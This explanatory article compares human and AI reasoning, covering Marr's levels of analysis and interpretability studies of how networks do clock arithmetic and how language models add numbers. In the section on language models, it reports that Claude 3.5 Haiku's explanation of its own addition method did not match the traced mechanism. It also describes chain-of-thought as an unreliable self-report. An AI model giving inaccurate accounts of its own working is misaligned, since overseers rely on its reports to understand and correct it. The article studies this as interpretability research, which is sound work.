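# Can humans reason the way AI systems do?

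## What would it mean for a person to reason the way an AI system does?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected numerical units, and training sets the strength of the connections. Such networks now write text, recognise images and play board games. Because nobody writes down the procedure a network should follow, it can learn a way of solving a problem that no person taught it, and some of these ways look nothing like what a person would do. Whether a person could reason in one of these ways depends a good deal on what counts as "the same way", since the phrase covers several different claims.

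A small sum shows how the claims differ. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 gives 3, since eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. One person counts on from 7, through 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 1 and 2, to 3. Another adds the numbers to get 15, then subtracts 12. A third turns each number into an angle. Each hour takes up 30 degrees of the dial, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. A hand that starts at the top and turns through both angles travels 450 degrees, which is one full circle plus 90 degrees, so it ends at the 3. With a real dial this person never has to subtract anything, because a hand that has gone round once is back at the top.

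### How a network comes to have a method

Suppose a network with units arranged in layers has to do this sum. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by the strength of its connection, adds the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as changing negative totals to zero. With inputs of 7 and 8 and connection strengths of 0.5 and −0.25, a unit would output 1.5. This output is called an activation, and it changes with the input. The connection strengths, or weights, make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to the output. Here it would produce twelve scores, one for each hour, and the hour with the highest score would be the answer.

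At the start the parameters are random, and the answers are no better than guesses. A training program compares the network's answer, say 10, with the right one, works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts each parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this with many thousands of sums. The perceptron, a machine from 1958, learned by adjusting its parameters according to whether its predictions were right, but it is much harder to tell which parameters to change in networks with more layers. Backpropagation, a way of working back from the error to each parameter, solved that problem in the 1980s, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* recounts.

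This loop only reduces the error, and contains no instructions for counting, subtracting or using angles. The procedure the trained network follows is its learned algorithm, which nobody specified in advance. For a while, that might be plain addition without the subtraction. This is a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer only in some cases, here the 66 of 144 possible sums that do not go past 12. As long as the other sums produce errors, training keeps changing the parameters.

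A language model gets its parameters in the same way, but from a different task, which is predicting the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. Each forward pass produces one new token, which is added to the text before the next pass. So a model given the clock sum can answer "3" straight away, or it can first write that 7 + 8 is 15 and that 15 − 12 is 3. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. Developers now train "reasoning" models to write long chains of thought, and the models' answers on logic tasks improve.

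It is safer to treat a model's chain of thought as a self-report than as its method of reasoning. A self-report is what a person or a model says about how it reached an answer, and it may or may not be right. Every token in the chain of thought comes out of a forward pass, and the text does not show what happened in that pass. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) calls such text at best a partial and unreliable record of the process behind the output.

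The developers of an AI system know a great deal about how it is built, but not what procedure it has learned. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, engineers understand the hardware, the software fixes the order of the multiplications, and developers choose the training objective. They can also print out every parameter, but a list of several billion numbers does not show whether a network counts, subtracts or turns angles. Older AI programs ran on rules that people had written, whereas the algorithms of language models are "not pre-defined", as Ku, Campbell and colleagues put it in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). The companies that build the models agree. Developers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language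 model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Interpretability research tries to supply the missing account. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines its mechanistic branch as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that each stand for one property of the input, such as a curve in an image or, on the clock, the fact that a sum has gone past 12. They cannot just label the units one by one, because a single unit often takes part in several unrelated features.

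Sometimes an AI system's algorithm can be translated clearly into steps a person could follow, and the steps are quite ordinary. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models with nearly all weights forced to zero, then studied how one of them closes a piece of quoted text in Python, a programming language in which the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. A handful of connections in the model detect the opening mark, classify it as single or double, and copy that type to the end of the text. These connections still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when only they were deleted. A person would close the quotation in much the same way. A learned algorithm therefore need not be strange, though the one that researchers recovered from a small network trained on clock arithmetic is much stranger.

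### Three levels of description

Psychologists had the same trouble with the brain long before. Many of them use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

Marr's computational level, the top one, describes what a machine computes and why, but not how it gets the answer. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should bring the money back. Together, these conditions define addition. Clock arithmetic has the further condition that adding twelve hours to any time leaves it unchanged.

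The middle level, the algorithmic one, consists of a representation and an algorithm. A representation is the form in which a system holds a piece of information. The numerals 37, XXXVII and binary 100101 all represent the same number, but some tasks are easier in one form than another. Powers of ten are easier to recognize in ordinary numerals, powers of two are easier to recognize in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The algorithm, the series of steps, depends on the representation. Carrying a 1 makes sense only with columns of digits, and turning a clock hand makes sense only with angles. A single representation usually allows more than one algorithm. With ordinary numbers, for example, counting on and subtracting 12 both work.

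The lowest level is the hardware. Marr's child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of the cash register. He also mentions an unbeatable noughts and crosses machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, illustrates how far hardware can vary more plainly, with code running on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

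The number of levels need not be three. Marr and Poggio had earlier proposed four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides the hardware level into three. Dividing the middle, algorithmic level is useful for comparing people with networks, because two methods can follow the same plan and still differ in every step.

### Four things "the same way" can mean

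In the least demanding sense, a person reasons the way an AI system does if both give the same answers. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this agreement at Marr's computational level weak equivalence. It reveals very little about whether they use the same method. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) borrows the example of two watches that both keep good time, one digital and one mechanical. Neural networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), researchers built six hundred networks around six different algorithms for checking whether a list of numbers is a permutation, and each network was right at least 96% of the time.

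A model's success at predicting human behaviour is no better evidence that it uses the same method as people. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million choices by participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still predicts their choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean, whereas the people in the experiments presumably did.

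Two reasoners may also share a general strategy. The person who computes 15 − 12 and the person who turns a hand through 450 degrees both add the two amounts and then subtract a full round. They share only this plan, since one works with numerals and the other with angles. The person who counts on does not share it, because she goes back to 1 partway through and never has a total of 15 to reduce. This standard is loose, because almost any two methods meet it under a vague enough description of the strategy. Still, it is often what people mean when they say they picked up a trick from someone.

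A much more demanding claim is that two reasoners go through the same steps with the same representations. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence was a claim of this kind, requiring both the same algorithm and the same stock of basic operations to build it from. Answers alone cannot establish this, but other behaviour can help. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when conditions get hard, and Ku and colleagues list reaction times and patterns of error among the tools psychologists use to infer hidden steps. When adding hours on a clock, someone who counts on should take longer over 7 + 8 than over 7 + 2. Someone who subtracts 12 has extra work only when the sum goes past 12, and may sometimes forget that step and answer 15 instead of 3. Someone who turns angles imprecisely should answer 2 or 4 by mistake, and hardly ever 9. Marr and Poggio dropped their first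 algorithm for depth vision as a theory of the brain largely because of experiments with human observers, although what the algorithm computed had not changed.

Richardson and colleagues think this standard, which they rename "hard" equivalence, is neither attainable nor desirable for AI. A network trained on text is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain, and they see value in different routes to the same ability. They propose to compare people and machines by the activity of attempting, failing and revising. Their view seems reasonable for whole minds but less convincing for one narrow task, where the steps may be few enough to compare one by one, as in OpenAI's quotation-mark example.

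On the strictest reading, a person would have to perform the same physical operations as an AI system, and no person does. Brain cells pass molecules to one another across small gaps, while the units of an artificial network exist only as arithmetic on a chip. According to Quanta Magazine, it takes five to eight layers of these units to match the complexity of a single brain cell. This standard is too strict for most purposes, because it implies that Marr's child and the cash register do not add in the same way either. Hardware still matters, however. Marr noted that some algorithms suit some hardware better than others, and a chip can do billions of multiplications in a moment that would take a person with a pencil more than a lifetime.

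### Three ways to take up a method

Suppose a person who has always subtracted 12 tries the angle method instead. She can follow it on paper by writing down 210 and 240, adding them, subtracting 360, and dividing by 30. She doesn't need to keep the numbers in her head or understand why the method works. In principle, she can follow any method this way if someone can write it out as definite steps. The practical limit is time. Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how far a person can work through a model's computation and arrive at its output in reasonable time.

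She can also do it deliberately in her head, by holding the two angles in mind or picturing the hand as it turns. Her memory limits how many angles she can handle this way, so she could manage two but not twenty.

Or she can practise until the answer comes automatically. People who grew up with dials often see that eight hours after seven is three without being able to name a step. Richardson and colleagues stress that much of what practice builds is tacit, meaning that the practitioner cannot put it into words. A method that runs outside awareness may be the nearest human counterpart to a single forward pass, and working on paper the nearest to a chain of thought, though the comparison is loose. But someone who has practised with angles for a year may be turning angles very fast or may just have memorised the 144 answers, and an observer could not tell which from her account. The observer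 would have to look at her errors and timing, much as with a machine.

This raises two questions. The first is whether people can adopt the methods that networks have learned, and if so, in which of the four senses and by which of the three routes. The second is why researchers find a learned method so hard to explain when it is unlike anything people do. Answering one question does not answer the other. A child can turn the hand of a clock correctly without knowing why a full turn makes no difference to the result, and a researcher may be able to explain a method that would take a person more than a lifetime to carry out.

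## How does a small network do clock arithmetic?

Suppose the dial has 113 hours instead of 12, numbered from 0 to 112. On it, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 is 17. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do it and recovered the learned algorithm from the parameters. Other researchers have studied the same task many times since and still disagree about a step in the middle of the algorithm.

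The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design that language models use. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign. Each number arrives as a row of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's place and zeros everywhere else. Nothing in the input indicates that 51 is one more than 50, or even that numbers have sizes. The network replaces each row with a list of 128 learned numbers, called an embedding. Four attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another, bring the two numbers together at the equals sign. A layer of 512 units then processes the result, and a final step produces 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

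There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest as a test. It soon got every training pair right while doing badly on the others, so at this stage it had only memorised answers. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". A team at OpenAI had stumbled on it with a 97-hour dial when a colleague went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*

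Nanda and colleagues found that the general method behind the apparently sudden jump formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the memorised answers were still in place. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight. The general method works with smaller weights than a long list of memorised sums requires, so weight decay eventually removed the list. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never got past memorising.

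### From numbers to angles

The method that replaced the list turns numbers into angles, as the person with the clock hand does. The network, however, uses several hands that turn at different speeds. A hand's speed is its frequency, k. At frequency 1, each extra hour moves the hand by one mark, or about 3.2 degrees. At frequency 40, it moves the hand by 40 marks, or about 127 degrees. In radians, where a full circle is 2π, the angle for each hour is w = 2πk/113.

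The network stores the position of the hand's tip as two numbers, rather than storing the angle itself. If the hand has length 1 and starts at the top of the dial, the cosine of the angle is the tip's height above the centre and the sine is its distance to the right. At frequency 1, the number 50 puts the hand at 159.3 degrees, where the cosine is −0.935 and the sine is 0.354. The number 80 puts it at 254.9 degrees, where the cosine is −0.261 and the sine is −0.965.

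Next the network has to find where the hand would point after both turns. Simply adding the two cosines would not work. Two identities from school trigonometry do the job, and they need only products of the four numbers above:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 50 and 80, the cosine is (−0.935 × −0.261) − (0.354 × −0.965) = 0.586, and the sine is about 0.81. The hand for 17 has the same cosine and sine, since 130 and 17 are at the same place on the dial.

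The last step gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a+b−c). Another identity supplies it from numbers that the network already has:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

The score measures how closely the hand for the sum points at the mark for c. It is 1 when the hand points straight at the mark, 0 when it points at right angles to it, and −1 when it points the opposite way. For c = 17, the difference a+b−c is 113, a full circle, so the score is 1. The network computes this score for all 113 candidates at each of its frequencies, adds up each candidate's scores, and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

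### Why one hand is not enough

At frequency 1, the right answer, 17, scores 1, but 16 and 18 are only one mark away and each score 0.998. A person reading a dial with 113 marks would also have trouble telling adjacent marks apart. The ranking is still correct, but small errors in the arithmetic could change it, and training rewards a larger margin.

Frequency 40 separates these neighbours easily because it puts 18 at 127 degrees from 17, where 18 scores about −0.61. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives 17 a total of 2 and 18 a total of only 0.39.

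But frequency 40 also has near misses. The candidates 65 and 82 score 0.998 there, though they score poorly at frequency 1. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has two near misses this close, and changing the frequency only changes which numbers they are. Two frequencies are also not enough to separate the right answer clearly from every other candidate. The candidate 20 scores 0.986 at frequency 1 and 0.925 at frequency 40, a total of 1.91 against 2 for the right answer.

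The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the scores for 50 + 80 at each of them, with equal weight for each frequency to keep the sum simple:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −2.0 |
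| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14, the candidate 25 scores almost as high as the correct answer, but frequency 35 lowers its total. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie at 2.6, well below the correct answer's 5.

These five numbers aren't special. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how training selects the frequencies in a simpler network with a 23-hour dial. Every unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The one that is strongest and best aligned at the start grows much faster than the others, until it is the only one left in that unit. Each unit alone gives a noisy signal about the answer, but the errors cancel when the outputs of hundreds of units are combined. A network trained from another random start would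 therefore be likely to end up with different frequencies, but it would use them in the same way.

### How the researchers tested the account

Many formulas would give the right answer to 50 + 80, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence that the network used this one. They first broke the embedding down into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five.

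They then looked for the sums themselves in the 512-unit layer and found patterns of activation that behaved like cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b). These formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the patterns, and 433 of the units each mainly followed a single frequency. The network produces more than 1.4 million scores over all pairs of inputs, and a weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in them.

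A close fit suggests but doesn't prove that the network uses these frequencies to produce its answers, so the researchers also altered the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. When they replaced the 433 units with the formulas meant to describe them, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. These interventions are better evidence than the curve-fitting because they show that the answers depend almost entirely on those five frequencies.

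*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this account describes what goes into the layer of 512 units and what comes out, but not how the units turn the input into the output. The disagreement about the algorithm is roughly about that same step.

### A pizza instead of a clock

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. A layer of ordinary units has no direct way to multiply two inputs. Attention does, because one number can affect how much weight a head gives the other. To see what happens without that option, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer on a 59-hour dial, one with normal attention and one whose attention always gave both numbers the same fixed weight. Both learned the task. The network with normal attention seemed to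 use the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues called the "clock". The other seemed to use a different method, the "pizza".

The pizza method is easiest to see on the 12-hour dial. For 7 + 8, it takes the point halfway between the 7 and the 8, which lies in the direction of half past seven, a little inside the rim. The halfway point of 5 and 10 lies in the same direction but much closer to the centre, and the halfway point of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and their halfway points all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the twelve possible sums has its own line, so the method finds the sum by finding the line nearest to the halfway point. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

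Finding a halfway point takes only an average, and the remaining step needs something like an absolute value, which ordinary units can easily supply. The price is a weakness that the clock does not have. The halfway point of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the dial, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. At the centre all the lines meet, and nothing distinguishes one sum from another. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor:

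score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8 on the 12-hour dial, so it has little effect. It is 0 for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, so every candidate answer gets the same score.

That difference let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart by their failures, much as Marr had suggested for theories of the brain. A 59-hour dial has no exactly opposite hours, but some pairs come close. When the researchers cut the fixed-attention network down to a single frequency, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely on pairs a certain distance apart. With three frequencies, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, since a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually not opposite at another. The normal-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the two numbers. With one frequency isolated, the pizza formula also explained about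 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Yip and colleagues later opened up the layer of units in the pizza networks. The halfway point of a and b has half the angle of their sum, so the layer has to double that angle. Each unit responds most strongly to one particular direction and adds to the score of the candidate at twice that angle. Together, the units add up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve, as students do when they first learn integration. With infinitely many units the total would be exact:

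∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos k(a+b−c)

Here ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, k is the angle per hour, and the integral runs over all directions φ around the circle. A real network has a few hundred units, so its area is approximate. Yip and colleagues used the formula to put a limit on the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of inputs, and the interpretation also held in another 150 transformers.

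Other networks were harder to classify. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, they saw a fairly sharp switch between the methods, but some networks in between may use a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another. *The Clock and the Pizza* also describes networks, more often deep ones, in which the numbers do not form a circle. Ziming Liu, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that clocks and pizzas were cases where the network "just happens" to find something people can interpret. According to the magazine, his team recognised some variety of clock or pizza in about 40% of the learned algorithms and had not deciphered the rest.

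### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the methods small networks learn for the same sums are less different than they look. The clock and pizza methods, they argue, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If the methods were unrelated, researchers would have to decipher every network from scratch.

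The exact theorem works on a 12-hour dial because 12 is 3 × 4. To add 7 and 8, we can first divide each by 3, which leaves remainders of 1 and 2. These add up to 3, so the answer must be divisible by 3, which leaves 3, 6, 9 and 12 as possible hours. Dividing 7 and 8 by 4 leaves remainders of 3 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Only 3, 7 and 11 do, and the only hour in both lists is 3.

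The hours on a 113-hour dial can't be sorted into exact groups this way because 113 is prime, but a frequency can still sort them into loose groups. At frequency 14, eight hours move the hand 112 marks, one short of a full circle, so the hands for 9, 17 and 25 point in almost the same direction. At frequency 35, the hands closest to the one for 17 are those for 59 and 88. A unit that follows frequency 14 becomes active for one loose group, a unit that follows frequency 35 becomes active for another, and 17 stands out because it belongs to both. McCracken and colleagues call these groups "approximate cosets", after the exact groups in the theorem. Each near miss in the table above shares a loose group with the right answer at some frequency.

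Each added frequency, or hand, rules out many wrong answers at once, so the number a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the dial. Doubling the hours should add a few frequencies at most. Networks trained on dials of widely varying sizes fitted this prediction well. On a 66-hour dial, where some exact groups exist, the networks also tended to learn the frequencies that produce them. But McCracken and colleagues could not explain why the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no embedding, learn every possible frequency, while networks with an added layer or an embedding learn only a handful.

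Whether this makes the clock and the pizza one algorithm depends on how closely two algorithms must match to count as the same. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of points in the same order but store the list of points differently. In this comparison, the clock and the pizza share a general strategy. A researcher who also compares the individual steps can accept all of the team's measurements and still call the algorithms different, because multiplying two waves is a different operation from averaging two points.

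In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers also challenged the difference in steps. They downloaded one "clock" network and one "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the units by frequency and examined each group's combined inputs. These should form a ring in a clock, with one point on the rim for each sum, but fill a disc in a pizza, because halfway points can lie anywhere inside the rim. Both networks had a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the versions with normal and fixed attention were again almost indistinguishable, and the researchers conclude that the pure clock does not arise naturally in practice.

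They also prove that the clock cannot occur in the first layer if each unit simply adds a wave for a to a wave for b and training treats the two inputs alike. Their measurements suggest that real networks come close to meeting these conditions, but they tested only one task, mostly on a 59-hour dial. The large difference that Zhong and colleagues found between the two networks' scores also remains a difficulty. Yip and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They found that pizza networks also use hands that move at twice the speed of their main ones. Two hours that are opposite at one speed coincide at double the speed, so the extra hands compensate where the pizza method is weak and make its scores look more like a clock's. The clock may therefore be a good summary of how these networks turn inputs into answers, and the pizza a better account of the steps in between.

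The beginning and end of the account are better supported. Nearly all of these studies find numbers coded as waves at certain frequencies and scores close to cos w(a+b−c). The same elements also appear in quite different networks. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a unit in a model trained on compositional arithmetic whose activity almost perfectly matches the predicted wave at frequency 11. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a model receives pictures of two numbers and has to draw their sum, and one of its layers contains the products that the trigonometric identities require.

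### Is the method alien or natural?

Most people would find this a bizarre way to add two numbers. Nanda told Quanta Magazine that it makes sense for something "built out of linear algebra", and that researchers have to learn to think the way a neural network does. One participant in an online debate about his team's result went further, arguing that the method is close to the obvious choice mathematically.

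The argument starts from the form of the input. The network never receives 50 as a quantity. It receives a row with a 1 in place 50, and it has to combine this with a row that has a 1 in place 80 to produce a row with a 1 in place 17. Mathematicians have a standard operation for this, called convolution. To fill in place t of the new row, go through every way of splitting t into two parts, multiply the first row's entry for one part by the second row's entry for the other, and add up the products:

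new row at t = Σ (first row at t − s) · (second row at s), summed over all s

For t = 17, one of the splits is 50 and 80, where both rows have a 1. All other products, for this and every other value of t, are zero, so the result is a single 1 in place 17.

Computing the sum this way takes thousands of multiplications, nearly all by zero. But any row of numbers can also be written as a mixture of waves, called its Fourier representation. This makes convolution much simpler, because each frequency in one row combines only with the same frequency in the other. The Fourier representation is essentially the only one that does this for every convolution, and a network can switch into it with a single matrix multiplication, the operation it is built to do. Programmers have long used the same trick to multiply very large numbers quickly. On this view, the method seems strange only if you picture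 the network receiving quantities.

One critic objected that the explanation came more than nine months after the discovery. Many things look inevitable once someone has found them, the critic argued, and predicting the algorithm before anyone looked inside the network would have been more convincing. The reply was that mathematical theories often explain existing observations first and predict new ones only later. That is a fair defence of the work, but it doesn't show that the algorithm was obvious.

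A more specific objection is that ordinary addition is also a convolution when the inputs are rows with a single 1, so by the same argument a network should learn waves for that too. There is some evidence that it instead turns each row back into a size and adds the sizes. Ordinary addition is the same as clock addition on a dial too big for any sum to go round, so none of the network's training examples wrap around, and sizes on a straight line fit them perfectly well. Once sums wrap around, they fit a circle rather than a line. So convolution alone probably does not explain the method, and the wrap-around seems to matter too.

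Another participant thought the method was hardly alien, because teachers explain this kind of arithmetic with a clock. The cosine and sine are the coordinates of the tip of the hand, and the extra speeds weed out answers that almost fit. The comparison is persuasive for a single frequency. But a person with a clock reads off one mark, while the network scores all 113 and adds up the results for several hands, which nobody learns to do at school.

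One commenter also reported that someone had come up with the algorithm independently, by asking how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. The report is second-hand and lacks details, so it is weak evidence of how many people could do the same. If the report is accurate, a person found the network's method without looking inside a network, by reasoning from what a transformer can do easily rather than from how people add.

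## How do language models add numbers, and do they describe their method correctly?

A network trained only on clock sums can use all its parameters for that task. A language model learns to add as part of learning to predict text, some of which contains sums. People can also ask a language model how it got an answer and compare its explanation with what they find inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had done so, its explanation did not match what they had traced.

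### Two paths to 95

The model answered without writing out any working. To see how it reached the answer, the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the model's layers, with 30 million features in place of the model's units. They then mapped which features made others more or less active. To find out what a feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for the size of the total shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits as a regularly repeating pattern.

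Two main paths ran side by side. One worked with rough sizes. A feature for adding a number near 57 fed another for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activated a feature for totals near 92. The other path handled only the last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 fed one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and this activated a feature for totals ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

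This account has no step for carrying the 1. In column addition, 6 + 9 makes 15, so a 1 moves to the tens column. Here the tens digit comes from the estimate of the whole total, which already includes the 6 and the 9. The two methods should therefore sometimes produce different errors. If the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. But an estimate of 101 would lead to 105, and forgetting to carry never makes a total too big.

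The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. The model needs such entries because a single unit can only add up a contribution from each number and become active if the result is high enough. Suppose a unit should become active only when the total is 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four numbers also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the contributions are high enough in both of the sums that make 5, they must be high enough in at least one of the others, so the unit would wrongly become active for a total of 4 or 6. Features for particular pairs of digits provide an intermediate step between the digits and their total.

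The researchers tested the map by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the exact digits are not a reliable guide to the mechanism. Suppressing the rough-size features disturbed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

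The feature for 6 and 9 was also active on text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. It seems to use the same small table whenever a text calls for addition, even implicitly.

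The map leaves a lot out. The imitation network reproduces Claude imperfectly. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those. The interventions support the two main paths, but other parts of the model may also contribute to the answer.

### Numbers on a spiral

A map of features shows which ones affect which others, but not how a model represents a number such as 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, investigated this in three mid-sized models that anyone can download. On the same 10,000 sums, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

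All three hold a number partly as a position on a line and partly as a set of angles, like the hands in the clock networks. Here the hands go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which suits decimal numbers well. The hand with a period of 10 gives the last digit, and the hand with a period of 2 tells odd from even. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Each step is higher than the one before, but with a period of 10 every tenth step faces the same way. The full description of a number a uses nine quantities:

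a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles at each period, where a full circle of 360 degrees makes no difference:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Angle for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

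To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, such as 20 + 59 instead of 36 + 59. They then overwrote its activations for 20 with the ones the helix predicts for 36. If the helix holds the right information, the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, should rise. Averaged over many such pairs, the score for the original answer rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activations, and 6.13 with a general statistical summary of the activations that also had nine components. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The helix did worse than the general summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so these models probably store something else about numbers as well.

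The method looks like the trigonometric one from the clock networks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call it the "clock". They could not find the operation that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95, but they suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities. Since the discovery of the pizza method, finding the expected input and output is only weak evidence that the model uses the expected step between them.

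In principle, a line alone would be enough for addition, but GPT-J's line is too noisy to give exact answers, and the angles make up for this. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this use of angles to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules, which show numbers as lengths. The last digit of a written number repeats every ten numbers, so people also use one of these periods whenever they write a number.

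In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong signals at similar periods (2, 5 and 10) in much newer models, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They also found these signals in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no arithmetic. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a simple classifier could not read the last digit from the LSTM at all. A periodic signal therefore does not prove that a model can use it. The overwriting experiments are much better evidence that models use these signals, but they cover only the three older models.

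### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

A few months before the helix paper, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, and argued that these models have no single method for arithmetic and instead use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely.

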